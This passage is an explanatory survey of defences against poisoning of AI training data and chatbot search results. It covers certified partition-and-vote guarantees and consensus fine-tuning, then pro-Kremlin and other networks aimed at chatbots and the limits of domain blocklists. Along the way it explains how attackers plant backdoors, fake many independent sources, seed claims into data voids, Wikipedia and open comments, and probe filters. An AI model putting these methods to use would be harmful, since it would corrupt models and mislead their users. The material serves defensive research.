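A certified guarantee is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given result. The proofs for hostile sources require the developer to know which source supplied each example, and most assume a limit on how many sources the attacker controls. An older result restricts what any method can achieve without source labels.

### The limit when nobody knows who supplied what

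In 1993, Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that receives examples one at a time. Each example has a fixed probability of coming from an attacker, who knows the right answers and everything the learner has done so far. Kearns and Li proved that no method can guarantee an error rate below ε unless the attacker's share of the examples is below

ε / (1 + ε).

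An error rate of 10% can be guaranteed only if the attacker controls less than about 9.1% of the training data. Collecting more data or using a faster computer doesn't raise this limit.

The proof describes two situations that look identical to the learner. Suppose a model learns from owners' reports which cars are reliable, and an attacker adds 200 false reports to 2,000 honest ones:

| Car | Honest reports | Attacker's reports | What the learner sees |
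|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 reliable | None | 900 reliable |
| B | 100 reliable | 100 unreliable | 100 of each |
| C | 900 unreliable | None | 900 unreliable |
| D | 100 unreliable | 100 reliable | 100 of each |

An attacker could produce the same totals if D were the reliable car and B the unreliable one. The learner therefore has to guess, and a wrong guess contradicts 10% of the honest reports. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,200 reports, or 9.1%. With ten times as many reports of every kind, B and D would have 1,000 of each and the learner would still have to guess.

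This limit is less worrying when the attacker's share of the data is tiny. In the largest model trained by Souly and colleagues, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, and at that share the limit rules out only error rates about that low. But a model with a low average error can still have a backdoor.

### What source labels add

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem with the data divided by source. Each source supplies the same number of examples, and the attacker can rewrite all the data in some of the sources. The paper proves that if fewer than half the sources are hostile, a learner can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable error, given enough data from each source.

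To see why, suppose the 2,200 car reports came from eleven websites with 200 reports each, and one hostile site supplied all the false ones. Ten sites agree that B is reliable and D isn't, and one site disagrees. The learner no longer has to guess which reports to believe, even though the totals haven't changed.

The general method compares every pair of sources by looking for the model whose error differs most between them:

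d(i, j) = the largest value of |error of h on source i − error of h on source j|, over all models h under consideration.

In the car example, a model with the right answers makes no errors on the ten honest sites and gets every report on the hostile site wrong, so the distance is 1, the maximum. In practice, honest sources differ slightly by chance, so the method sets a threshold based on the expected size of those differences. It keeps a source if at least half of the other sources are within that threshold, then trains as usual on the sources it kept.

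Honest sources are close to one another and form a majority, so the method keeps all of them with high probability. To pass, a source must be close to half of the others. There are too few hostile sources to make up that half, so a hostile source can pass only if it is close to at least one honest source. Every model then has nearly the same error on the hostile source as on honest data, which limits how far the source can mislead training. The proof therefore covers an adaptive attacker who knows the method and has seen all the data.

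Leaving out the terms for how confident the learner wants to be, the main bound is

extra error ≤ 2 × s(km) + 6α × s(m).

Extra error means error beyond that of the best available model. There are k honest sources with m examples each, and α is the share of sources that are hostile. The function s(n) is the largest gap to expect between a model's measured error on n examples and its true error. For many common types of model it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which makes the bound roughly

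1/√(km) + α/√m.

The first term is the error the learner could expect from the honest data alone, and the second is the error added by not knowing which sources are honest. The next table gives both terms when a fifth of the sources are hostile. It ignores constants, so the numbers are useful only for comparison with each other.

| Sources | Examples per source | First term | Second term | Total |
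|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.0011 | 0.0020 | 0.0031 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0020 | 0.0024 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.0010 |

A learner with one honest source of 10,000 examples would have a value of 0.01, so pooling data is worthwhile even when some partners are hostile. Ten times as many examples from each source helps much more than ten times as many sources. Konstantinov and colleagues also proved that for some data, no method can reliably get the error below α/(8m), however many sources there are. This is a problem for a web corpus, because a developer can easily add more sites but can't make a small site publish more.

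### What the guarantee leaves out

A developer who merges all the data before training loses the guarantee, even with a training method designed to resist bad examples. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that for some data that a perfect model could classify without error, the merged approach has more than a one in twenty chance of an error above

α / (8(1 − α)).

With a fifth of the sources hostile, that is about 3.1%, and more data doesn't reduce it. The attacker still controls only the same sources, but the developer has discarded the information needed to identify them. A pipeline that pools all its pages and judges them individually discards much the same information.

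The attacker can also make the labels useless by posting on honest sites. In the car example, the attacker could post the 200 false reports as comments on the ten honest sites, 20 on each. Every site would then have equal numbers of reports for and against B, and comparing sites would show nothing wrong. Under the theorem, all ten count as corrupted, so its condition that most sources are honest no longer holds. The motoring blog may therefore count as corrupted because it has open comments.

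The theorem also doesn't rule out backdoors, because it bounds only average error. Suppose a site has 100,000 pages and 250 of them contain a backdoor. Those pages are 0.25% of the site, so they can change any model's error on it by at most 0.25 percentage points. By the rough 1/√m rule, chance alone could produce a difference of about 0.3 points, so the method would probably keep the site. The resulting model could satisfy the bound and still misbehave whenever the trigger appeared.

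### Starting from data the developer trusts

A small trusted dataset removes the need for an honest majority. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, measured each source's distance from such a dataset, T, using the same kind of comparison between models. Instead of keeping or dropping sources, they gave each one a weight w, with all the weights adding up to 1, and chose the weights that minimise

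Σ wᵢ × d(i, T) + λ × √(Σ wᵢ² / mᵢ).

The first part favours sources that resemble the trusted data, and the second favours spreading the weight over as many examples as possible. When λ is close to zero, nearly all the weight goes to the source most like the trusted data. When λ is very large, each source's weight is proportional to its size. Konstantinov and Lampert chose λ by testing on the trusted data.

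In experiments, they corrupted some of the sources in several ways and compared the weighted method with two simpler ones: training on all the data and training only on the trusted data. The weighted method did better than both for every type and amount of corruption they tried.

A Sybil attacker gains less here, because creating many false sources doesn't make any of them look more trustworthy. But the theory assumes a weaker attacker, who can choose what kind of data a hostile source produces but can't pick each example. An attacker who can pick them could fill most of a source with copies of ordinary material and add a few poisoned items, which would hardly change the source's distance from the trusted data.

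### Training many models and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed a defence that guarantees individual answers instead of average error. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and has the models vote on every answer. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself, so adding or removing an example affects one part and therefore at most one vote. The proof assumes the worst case, in which one poisoned example gives the attacker full control of the vote from its part.

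Levine and Feizi assigned each example separately, but the same proof works if the rule assigns whole domains. Suppose a developer splits a corpus into 100 parts by domain, and the models vote 70 to 30 that a car is reliable. Changing one vote narrows the gap by two, so the number of votes the attacker has to change is about

(70 − 30) / 2 = 20.

Changing 20 votes produces a 50–50 tie, and the attacker must change a 21st if the tie-breaking rule favours the original answer. The attacker needs at least one hostile domain for each changed vote. A hostile domain with a million pages still affects only one vote, because all its pages are in the same part.

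If the developer had assigned each page separately, 250 poisoned pages from a single domain would end up in about 92 of the 100 parts. The vote would then guarantee nothing, although a few bad pages in each part might not change the models' answers.

The 20 domains also have to be in 20 different parts that would otherwise have voted with the majority. If domains are assigned to parts at random, the attacker needs about 33 on average. An attacker who knows the assignment rule can test domain names before registering any and choose 20 that meet this condition.

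*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting also protects against backdoors planted through the training data. The developer can count the votes on an input that contains the trigger just as on any other. If the clean models favor the right answer by a wide enough margin, a few poisoned models can't change the outcome.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this on handwritten digits, German traffic signs and the CIFAR-10 photographs. The last column gives the number of images an attacker could add or remove with at least half of the test answers still correct.

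| Data | Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
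| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, as under half were correct |

More parts mean more votes, and an attacker may have to change up to about half of them, so the guarantee can in principle be stronger. It did get stronger for the digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples. On the photographs, adding parts made the models so unreliable that the winning margins shrank and the guarantee weakened.

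Later work has tried to strengthen these guarantees. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses every example in several models and adjusts the proof to match. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) examines how easily poison could change each model, instead of assuming that one bad example is always enough to change it. For attacks that only change labels, this gave stronger guarantees while splitting the training data into far fewer parts.

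Defences against attacks in general may not have much room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that splitting and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's central conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from small amounts of data.

### Guarantees for language models

Guarantees of this kind are harder to give for a language model because it writes one token at a time, and a change to one token can affect all the later ones. Many changes are also harmless, such as starting an answer with a different word. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes a guarantee that the output won't change at all from a guarantee that poison can't produce a particular harmful output.

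A guarantee that an attacker can't force a particular harmful answer can be much stronger than a guarantee that the answer won't change at all. Suppose 100 models cast 50 votes for one answer, 45 for another and 5 for a harmful third. An attacker can change the winner by switching three votes from the first answer to the second. To make the harmful answer win, the attacker must switch 29 votes, because that answer has to overtake both of the others.

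Ghitu and Wicker tested this on a model that chooses which software tool to use. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. In at least half of the test cases, an attacker would have had to change about 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system choose a different tool. The models' vote was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running all 500 models on one graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds, but running them in parallel on more hardware would avoid most of the delay.

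The guarantees were much weaker for ordinary chat. Ghitu and Wicker trained three small models on people's preferences between answers, with the data split into 20 parts. If an attacker changed one training example, simple voting guaranteed that about the first six tokens of an answer would stay the same. With nine changed examples, the guarantee covered half a token or less on average.

The vote did better against a real attack than these guarantees might suggest, though the attack was static. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model, but less than 6% of the time against the vote.

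All the copies in each experiment started from the same pretrained model, so the guarantees cover only the data added afterwards. If that model already contained a backdoor, every copy would start with it. Extending the guarantees to pretraining would require pretraining hundreds of separate models, each on a small share of the corpus.

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, also used separate models, but without a proof. They fine-tuned one model on each source's dataset and had the models write new training answers together. They changed a token's probability from the original model's only if all the fine-tuned models had moved it in the same direction, and then they used the smallest of those changes. They then trained a single new model on the answers, which avoids running all the separate models for every question.

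In one test, four source models learned to identify what a user was asking for, and some of them also learned to give bad medical advice. The final model identified requests correctly about 87% of the time, up from 66% before fine-tuning. It gave bad medical advice in at most 5% of answers, even when three of the four sources had learned to give it. The rule required all four sources to agree, so one good source was enough to block the bad advice from the other three.

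The method also worked against hidden preferences of the kind studied in *Phantom Transfer*. When one source secretly encouraged a liking for pandas and another a liking for eagles, the final model named those animals only about half a percentage point more often than the original model. Narang and colleagues haven't tested sources that adapt their data to the rule.

### When honest sources differ

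The proof by Konstantinov and colleagues assumes that all honest sources supply the same kind of data, apart from chance differences. That might be true of hospitals using the same scanner, but not of a motoring blog, a law journal and a recipe site. The method would measure a large distance between them and could drop all three.

Collecting more data from each site makes this worse. The threshold allows only for chance differences between sites, so it gets stricter as the amount of data grows, while the real differences between a blog and a law journal remain. If no group of similar sites makes up half of the corpus, the method accepts no sources.

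Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Qiao about honest sources that cover different subjects but agree on the right answers. A developer can learn a good model for each of these sources, but not one good model for all of them. The developer could compare each site only with similar ones, such as one motoring blog with others, but an attacker would then need a majority only within that smaller group.

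Deep Partition Aggregation doesn't require honest sources to resemble one another, and it never drops a site for being unusual. But disagreement reduces the winning margin. If only a few of the 100 parts contain anything about a rare car, most of the models vote without relevant training data, and the result might be 40 to 38. One changed vote would then produce a tie, so the guarantee is weakest on obscure subjects, which the fewest honest sources cover.

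Narang and colleagues showed that requiring all sources to agree can remove a behavior that most of them share. They taught three of four source models, but not the fourth, to end every answer with a joke. Under the unanimous rule, none of 128 test answers ended with a joke. When the agreement of any three models was enough, 104 did. But the three-out-of-four rule also keeps behavior that three hostile sources share. In the medical test, it let through 1 bad answer in 80 with one bad source, 13 with two and 36 with three.

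### When one party can pose as many sources

Any method that only compares sources needs a majority of them to be honest. If half the sources say B is reliable and the other half say D is, either half could be the honest one. An attacker who controls half the sources can make them agree with one another just as honest sources would, which leaves the learner no better off than it was with the merged car reports.

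An attacker rarely needs to buy a majority of all the domains on the web, which would be expensive. In the 70–30 vote, 20 domains were enough, and they would cost $200 a year at an assumed price of $10 each. If a developer counts subdomains or user accounts as separate sources, an attacker may be able to create more sources for free.

Adding more models raises the attacker's cost slowly. The guarantee can cover at most about half as many hostile domains as there are models, so forcing an attacker to buy 10,000 domains, for about $100,000 at the same assumed price, would take at least 20,000 models in near-total agreement. Dividing the 3.15 billion web documents in the Olmo 3 mix among them would leave each model with about 157,500, too few to train it well. The developer would also have to run all 20,000 models for every token.

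The guarantee means that an attacker must spend at least r × c to change a result, where r is the number of hostile sources needed and c is the cost of getting one more source accepted as independent. The proofs give r, but c depends entirely on how the developer decides what counts as a source. If contracts and identity checks raised the cost of faking one independent supplier to $5,000, overturning the same 70–30 vote would cost at least $100,000 instead of $200.

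A guarantee would mean little on the open web unless it were expensive for one party to pose as twenty independent sources and hard for an attacker to add text to other people's sites. An attacker who can post comments on 20 honestly run domains doesn't need to buy any. Both conditions are plausible for the contracted vendors and licensed providers that Narang and colleagues have in mind, but not for a web crawl.

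## Do domain blocklists work against propaganda networks aimed at chatbots?

A blocklist can keep a propaganda network's sites out of a chatbot's search results, but the one test that measured the effect on answers found no clear improvement. The best-documented case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin news sites unrelated to the Russian newspaper of the same name. Blocking it should be easier than stopping most of the attacks described so far, because researchers have spent years mapping its domains.

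### What the Pravda network publishes

The network had about 150 sites when NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, studied it in early 2025. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts the network's 2024 output at more than 3.6 million articles. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), about 40 of the sites are in Russian and have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine. The operators republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and government officials, and don't produce original articles.

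The German public broadcaster NDR analysed the network's German edition. The Czech news site Centrum.cz reports that the edition started in June 2023 and published over 800,000 articles in three years, and that 80% of its sources were Telegram channels. That is about 730 articles a day, but the average for June 2026 was 100, so the edition seems to have slowed considerably.

Researchers think the Pravda network is aimed at crawlers mainly because it seems badly suited to people. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing propaganda in bulk to influence language models. In *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, the group recalls finding the sites so hard to use that automated distribution looked like their main purpose. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that one Pravda site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

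This evidence is indirect. Centrum.cz describes the network's founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, as a web developer with a background in search engine optimisation. Publishing huge numbers of copied articles that few people read would also make sense if the network was trying to raise its rankings in ordinary search engines, and influencing chatbots was a later benefit.

### Training data and live search

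Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answers in two ways. The model may learn a claim from a page in its training data, or the chatbot may search the web while answering and repeat a claim from a page it finds. Only the first is data poisoning, but a blocklist can be used against either.

Reports often confuse training data with retrieved data, the pages a chatbot looks up. Meduza (2025) said in its headline that the network had flooded training data, but the NewsGuard passage it quoted referred to "retrieved data". The Alliance for Securing Democracy wrote that the network's articles end up in training data, then followed this with NewsGuard's results from chatbot answers. If a chatbot can search the web, its answers don't show what was in its training data.

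OpenAI raised this objection after a study found ChatGPT citing Russian state media. A company spokeswoman said the results concerned web search and did not show manipulation of the model, according to iPress' *ШІ на службі Кремля. Як чатботи поширюють підсанкційну російську пропаганду*, a Ukrainian summary of a Wired article.

A link to a Pravda page, or a claim too recent to have been in the training data, is good evidence that the chatbot found the material by searching. Researchers have to turn search off to learn what a model absorbed in training. The Institute of the Estonian Language did this for a benchmark described in The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*. It asked 60 models 75 questions in three languages about 14 propaganda narratives, and another model scored each answer from 1, for repeating Russian talking points, to 5. Anthropic's Claude models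 did best, and those from the French company Mistral were in the bottom third.

These scores show that some models resist propaganda better than others, but not that the Pravda network caused the difference. A model could have picked up the same talking points from Russian state media or from ordinary Russian-language discussions, and developers also differ in how they train models to handle disputed claims. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would compare two models trained on the same corpus except that one model's copy leaves out the network's pages.

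The network could supply only a small share of a training corpus. Its 3.6 million articles from 2024 would be about 0.0014% of the 252.6 billion documents the Olmo 3 team started with, and deduplication would remove many of them because they are copies. Centrum.cz cites the finding that 250 documents are enough to affect a model, but that finding was for a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, and Graf and colleagues needed far more text to shift a model's opinions. A training blocklist would also remove only the network's copies, so the same claims would remain on any of the original sites that the developer still allowed.

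### Why the results range from 5% to 70%

Most published measurements are of chatbots that could search the web. NewsGuard tested ten of them, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. It reported that 33% of the answers repeated one of the false stories.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues criticised this figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025). They wrote that NewsGuard hadn't released its full list of questions or its scoring rules, had used obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and had counted toward the figure some answers that identified the story as disinformation.

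The researchers wrote 13 questions for their own test. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned false claims that the mainstream press had widely debunked, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites. In April 2025, they put each question to four chatbots, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Four answers used such a link to support the claim.

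*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), reports much higher figures. All the questions concerned "data voids", subjects that pro-Kremlin sites promote but mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a false or contested claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%.

| Study | Questions | What the researchers counted | Result |
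|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 false stories from the network | Answers repeating the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 questions, some about obscure claims | Answers supporting the claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | The same questions | Answers linking to a Pravda site | 8% |
| NDR, 2026 | 30 queries | Answers citing the network | 2 of 30 |
| GDI, 2026 | Only subjects with little mainstream coverage | Answers repeating the claim, with or without a warning | 70% and 71% |

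Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. GDI's 70% includes answers that attributed the claim to Russia and warned that nobody had confirmed it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. NDR counted only citations of the network, so it would have missed an answer that repeated one of the network's stories from another site.

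GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Russian state media had reported this in July 2026, but according to GDI it had not happened. Mistral's answers ranged from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact. If GDI asked every question eight times, the 128 answers came from only 16 questions, so different questions could have changed the percentages considerably.

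The choice of questions also matters because a chatbot is more likely to find a propaganda site when few other sources cover the topic. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, all 34 links to Pravda sites appeared in answers to NewsGuard's questions or to the five questions closely matched to Pravda stories, and none appeared in answers about widely debunked claims. The team concluded that gaps in coverage explained the links better than successful manipulation did, since manipulation should have affected all kinds of questions.

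That last step is doubtful, because someone who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to choose subjects that nobody else covers. An invented event like the capture of Volnoye has no honest coverage to compete with. In *AI and Data Voids* (2025), Sadeghi, who works on this subject at NewsGuard, describes propagandists as exploiting such gaps. Alyukov and colleagues themselves accept that someone may create a gap artificially. Their results explain how chatbots come across these pages but can't settle whether the operators published them for that purpose.

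They do make it unlikely that ordinary users often see the network's claims. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine. According to Odessa Journal, about 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state or pro-Kremlin media, but the share was slightly over 10% for neutral questions and roughly 25% for manipulative ones.

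The American Sunlight Project used the 18% figure to estimate that people in the EU receive at least 504,000 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine each month. If most people ask neutral questions, the same calculation gives about 280,000. Both figures count answers that cite such a source, even to reject what it says.

### What blocking 191 sites changed

GDI proposes a regularly updated list of sites linked to hostile states, which chatbots would exclude from their searches. Blocking the Pravda sites is much easier than checking each of their claims about Ukrainian villages, and users would lose little because the network copies its articles from elsewhere.

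GDI tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude by comparing 34 pairs of answers. Without the blocklist, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers, but with it they appeared for only one. Ten answers agreed with the claim in one group and 13 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance.

The list therefore worked as a filter, but the test was too small to show whether it improved the answers. GDI would need about 330 answers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 35% to 25%, for example. Alternatively, the list may have had little effect. Claude may have found the same claims on unlisted sites, and some questions may themselves have suggested the answer.

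The links a chatbot cites are a poor guide to where its false answers came from. In the tests by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, but nearly all the links to Pravda sites came from Copilot. Blocking those sites would have changed the sources Copilot listed but might not have made Gemini's answers any more accurate.

A list limited to the Pravda network would also miss most of the Russian sources that chatbots cite. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* describes a NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence study of 31,739 chatbot answers to questions about elections in Latvia and Sweden. The researchers classed 4,531 citations as coming from hostile sources, and only 44 of these (1%) came from the Pravda network. The chatbots cited the Russian foreign ministry, the state outlet Sputnik and long-established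 Russian-language sites far more often.

The language of the question strongly affected how often chatbots cited hostile sources. In Latvia, 34.6% of answers in Russian cited at least one, compared with 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian. A longer blocklist would remove more of these citations, but there may be few other Russian-language sources for chatbots to cite instead.

No provider seems to have published a before-and-after test of its own blocking. Material from sites under official sanctions still reaches some models. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported on tests in which the British think tank Demos asked five models about 50 narratives from one such outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin set up in 2021. According to Lasi.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu*, 16.6% of the answers used the outlet's material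 in a way that could help spread the propaganda, while 52% rejected the claims. OpenAI replied that its tested model was no longer in use and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT.

### New domains and borrowed respectability

The simplest way to get around a blocklist is to register another domain. Centrum.cz reports that the network launched 41 new domains between April and December 2022. Daily updates to the list limit how long each new site is useful, but someone first has to notice the site and connect it to the network.

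Another way around a blocklist is to get a claim onto a site that no developer would block. NDR's journalists warn that the network also uses platforms such as Wikipedia. An edit timed to a Wikipedia snapshot may end up in training data, and a chatbot searching the live site could repeat a false claim at any time before an editor removes it. The chatbot would cite Wikipedia, so a blocklist of Pravda domains would have no effect.

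It can be hard to tell whether anyone planted such a claim. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* describes an engineer who asked three chatbots for maps of Ukraine, all of which coloured Crimea as Russian. The engineer traced this partly to Natural Earth, a free map database that lists Russia as sovereign there. Lautman treats the entry as part of a Russian campaign but offers no evidence that anyone acting for Russia put it there.

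Operators can also build sites that look respectable from the start. In the Bloomberg investigation *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) examined 73 leaked files about a plan called Project 2026. The files appear to come from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US, UK and EU sanctions. They describe copies of Wikipedia, news sites and fake think tanks meant to influence both people and chatbots. Most don't carry the agency's logo, but European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they believed the files were genuine.

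The Hanover Institute for Public Policy looks like an American think tank, but an advertising firm called Piro created it for the Israeli government, which has paid the firm $900,000, according to *Israel creates fake think tank in apparent bid to influence AI chatbots* (Gokmen, 2026). Its reports name no authors, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026), and 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes them as written by AI. The reports are neutral in tone and full of footnotes and statistics. A NewsGuard analyst said that language models favour concrete statistics and strong citations.

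| Operation | What the operators planned or claimed | What outsiders confirmed | Measured effect on chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project 2026, Armenia | A copy of Wikipedia with invented crimes by a leading politician, reaching 5,000 visitors a day within three months | Three sites with altered Wikipedia pages, which their hosting company later suspended | None reported |
| Project 2026, Germany | 200,000 pages already created, with 100 articles edited and six AI platforms "trained" each month | The documents don't name the sites | None reported |
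| Hanover Institute | Material written to suit the way language models judge credibility | More than 100 reports in August 2026 | None reported |

Bloomberg also confirmed that 42 websites shown in the leaked screenshots existed, almost all at the same internet address in Russia. This shows that the agency built something, but "training" six AI platforms a month may mean little more than publishing articles and hoping crawlers collect them. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and the quota in the planning document could be an example.

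Some fake institutes republish genuine research under false names. Fortune (2026) reported on the Burke Institute, which OpenAI connected to an influence campaign when it banned a group of Russian ChatGPT users. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's site and found that 34 were real academic papers attributed to people who hadn't written them. One paper on migration carried the name of a professor of food science. A content filter would be unlikely to reject such papers, and they could help the site build a good reputation before it published any propaganda. United24 Media reports that the Project 2026 files also describe fictitious think tanks, including a "World Center for Strategic Studies".

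### Correcting search and correcting a model

A provider that learns about a hostile site can remove it from its chatbot's search results the same day. But if a model has already trained on the site's pages, the developer has to train a new model or try to correct the old one with further training, without knowing exactly what it learned from those pages.

Speed also helps the propagandist, who can publish a page, ask the chatbot about it soon afterwards and rewrite it if the chatbot ignores it, without waiting months for a new model. An attack through search also needs very little material, since one page may be enough when no other page answers the question. The chatbot also goes from finding the page to writing the answer without any step like the safety training that weakened Graf and colleagues' poison.

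A domain discovered through search can still help filter training data. Archived pages keep their addresses, so a developer can apply today's list to crawls from 2023 before training the next model. This removes only pages on the listed domains, so copies of the same article elsewhere would remain.

### Who chooses the sites?

Governments and companies disagree about who should decide which outlets a chatbot may use. In the Wired article that iPress summarises, a European Commission representative said providers should block sites belonging to sanctioned media, including subdomains and newly created domains. The Russian embassy in London objected to any politically motivated restriction, saying such measures keep people from forming their own opinions. OpenAI said it was working to stop ChatGPT from spreading false information linked to state actors, and Elon Musk's company xAI replied only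 that the traditional media lie.

Providers can use public sanctions lists instead of writing their own, but these lists leave out many sites built to influence chatbots. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy, for example, states on its website whom it works for. The US Justice Department's register of foreign agents also contains at least one of the institute's reports, *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026). A provider could exclude everything governments pay for, but that would also remove official statements, and many people ask chatbots what a government's position is. If it excluded only what hostile governments pay for, it would need to decide which governments are hostile.

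Alyukov and colleagues warn that alarm about disinformation can increase support for repressive policies. They prefer warnings when a search finds few reliable sources, and more support for journalism on neglected subjects. GDI favours a blocklist but calls it a partial solution. It says citing a state-run site can be acceptable if the chatbot names the site and puts its claims in context.

In one answer about Volnoye, Claude said that all the reports it had found came from Sputnik and TASS, another Russian state outlet, and that it couldn't find independent confirmation. A blocklist that included both outlets might have prevented Claude from seeing the claim, but it could also have left Claude unable to tell the user where the claim came from.

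## What makes a source filter harder to get around?

A propagandist whose domain is on a blocklist can register another, so the list is easy to get around once the propagandist knows about it. A stronger measure takes money, time or effort to get around even after the attacker learns exactly how it works. Researchers have tested few source filters against attackers who have this knowledge, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of what many measures would require from each side.

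### What an attacker can learn about a secret filter

Keeping a filter secret does not hinder an attacker who already knows it, so the value of secrecy depends on how hard the filter is to learn about. Almost nothing about an open corpus is hidden. A private developer who starts from Common Crawl hides only the later steps, since anyone can check whether a page is in the archive.

Text written by a trained model can also reveal information about how its training data was filtered. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small language model as a classifier to identify which corpus a passage came from. It was right 74.8% of the time for C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, compared with 33.3% for guessing, although all three use similar filters on the same crawls. When the choice was only between C4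 and FineWeb, the classifier was right 88% of the time and two machine-learning researchers were right 63% of the time. The classifier could also recognise a corpus from text written by models trained on it. For a model trained on several sources, Mansour and Heckel used this to estimate how much of the training data came from each.

These clues don't give an attacker the list of admitted domains. Much of the difference between corpora was in the formatting. When the researchers removed line breaks, list markers and similar features, accuracy in telling C4 from FineWeb fell from 87% to 72%. An attacker might learn that a private filter resembles FineWeb's and test pages on the public version, but still wouldn't know whether the developer blocks the motoring blog.

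To find that out, the attacker would have to plant something on the blog and wait months for the next model. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, because the crawler may have missed the page, the filter may have dropped it, or the model may have trained on it without learning anything noticeable. Testing many sites at once gives more answers, but no sooner. In the earlier cost formula, F + cn/p, slow feedback raises F, the cost of learning about the filter. If the developer changes the filter for each model, the attacker has to spend much of F again.

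By the earlier calculation, attackers who don't know which pages pass the filter have to do up to eighteen times as much work. A single leaked list of those pages could quickly remove that protection.

### Should developers publish their filters?

Publishing a pipeline helps attackers, but it also helps people who look for poison. The CISPA team could find the tarpit page in FineWeb, and learn that the filters favor text with full stops, only because FineWeb's developers had released the corpus and described how they made it. Outsiders can't check a private corpus this way, so its developer has to find such problems alone.

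Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could use published pipelines to refine their poison, but say nobody has measured how much this would help. They also point out that in languages with little material online, poison may more easily make up a large share of the available text. Keeping the pipeline secret probably helps less in those languages, because an attacker has fewer sites to choose from and can guess that the developer needs most of them.

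A developer can avoid part of the problem by publishing the filter only after the crawl has closed. Editing a live site doesn't change the archived copy, so the filter is released too late to help attackers poison that corpus, though it could help them poison the next one if the developer reuses it.

### Changing or randomising the filter

A developer can also make a filter unpredictable even to someone who knows how it works. Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested this on a spam classifier, assuming that an attacker controlled 20% of the training data. Their filter removed the examples furthest from the centre of each class. A strict distance limit removes unpoisoned emails, while a loose one admits more harmful poison.

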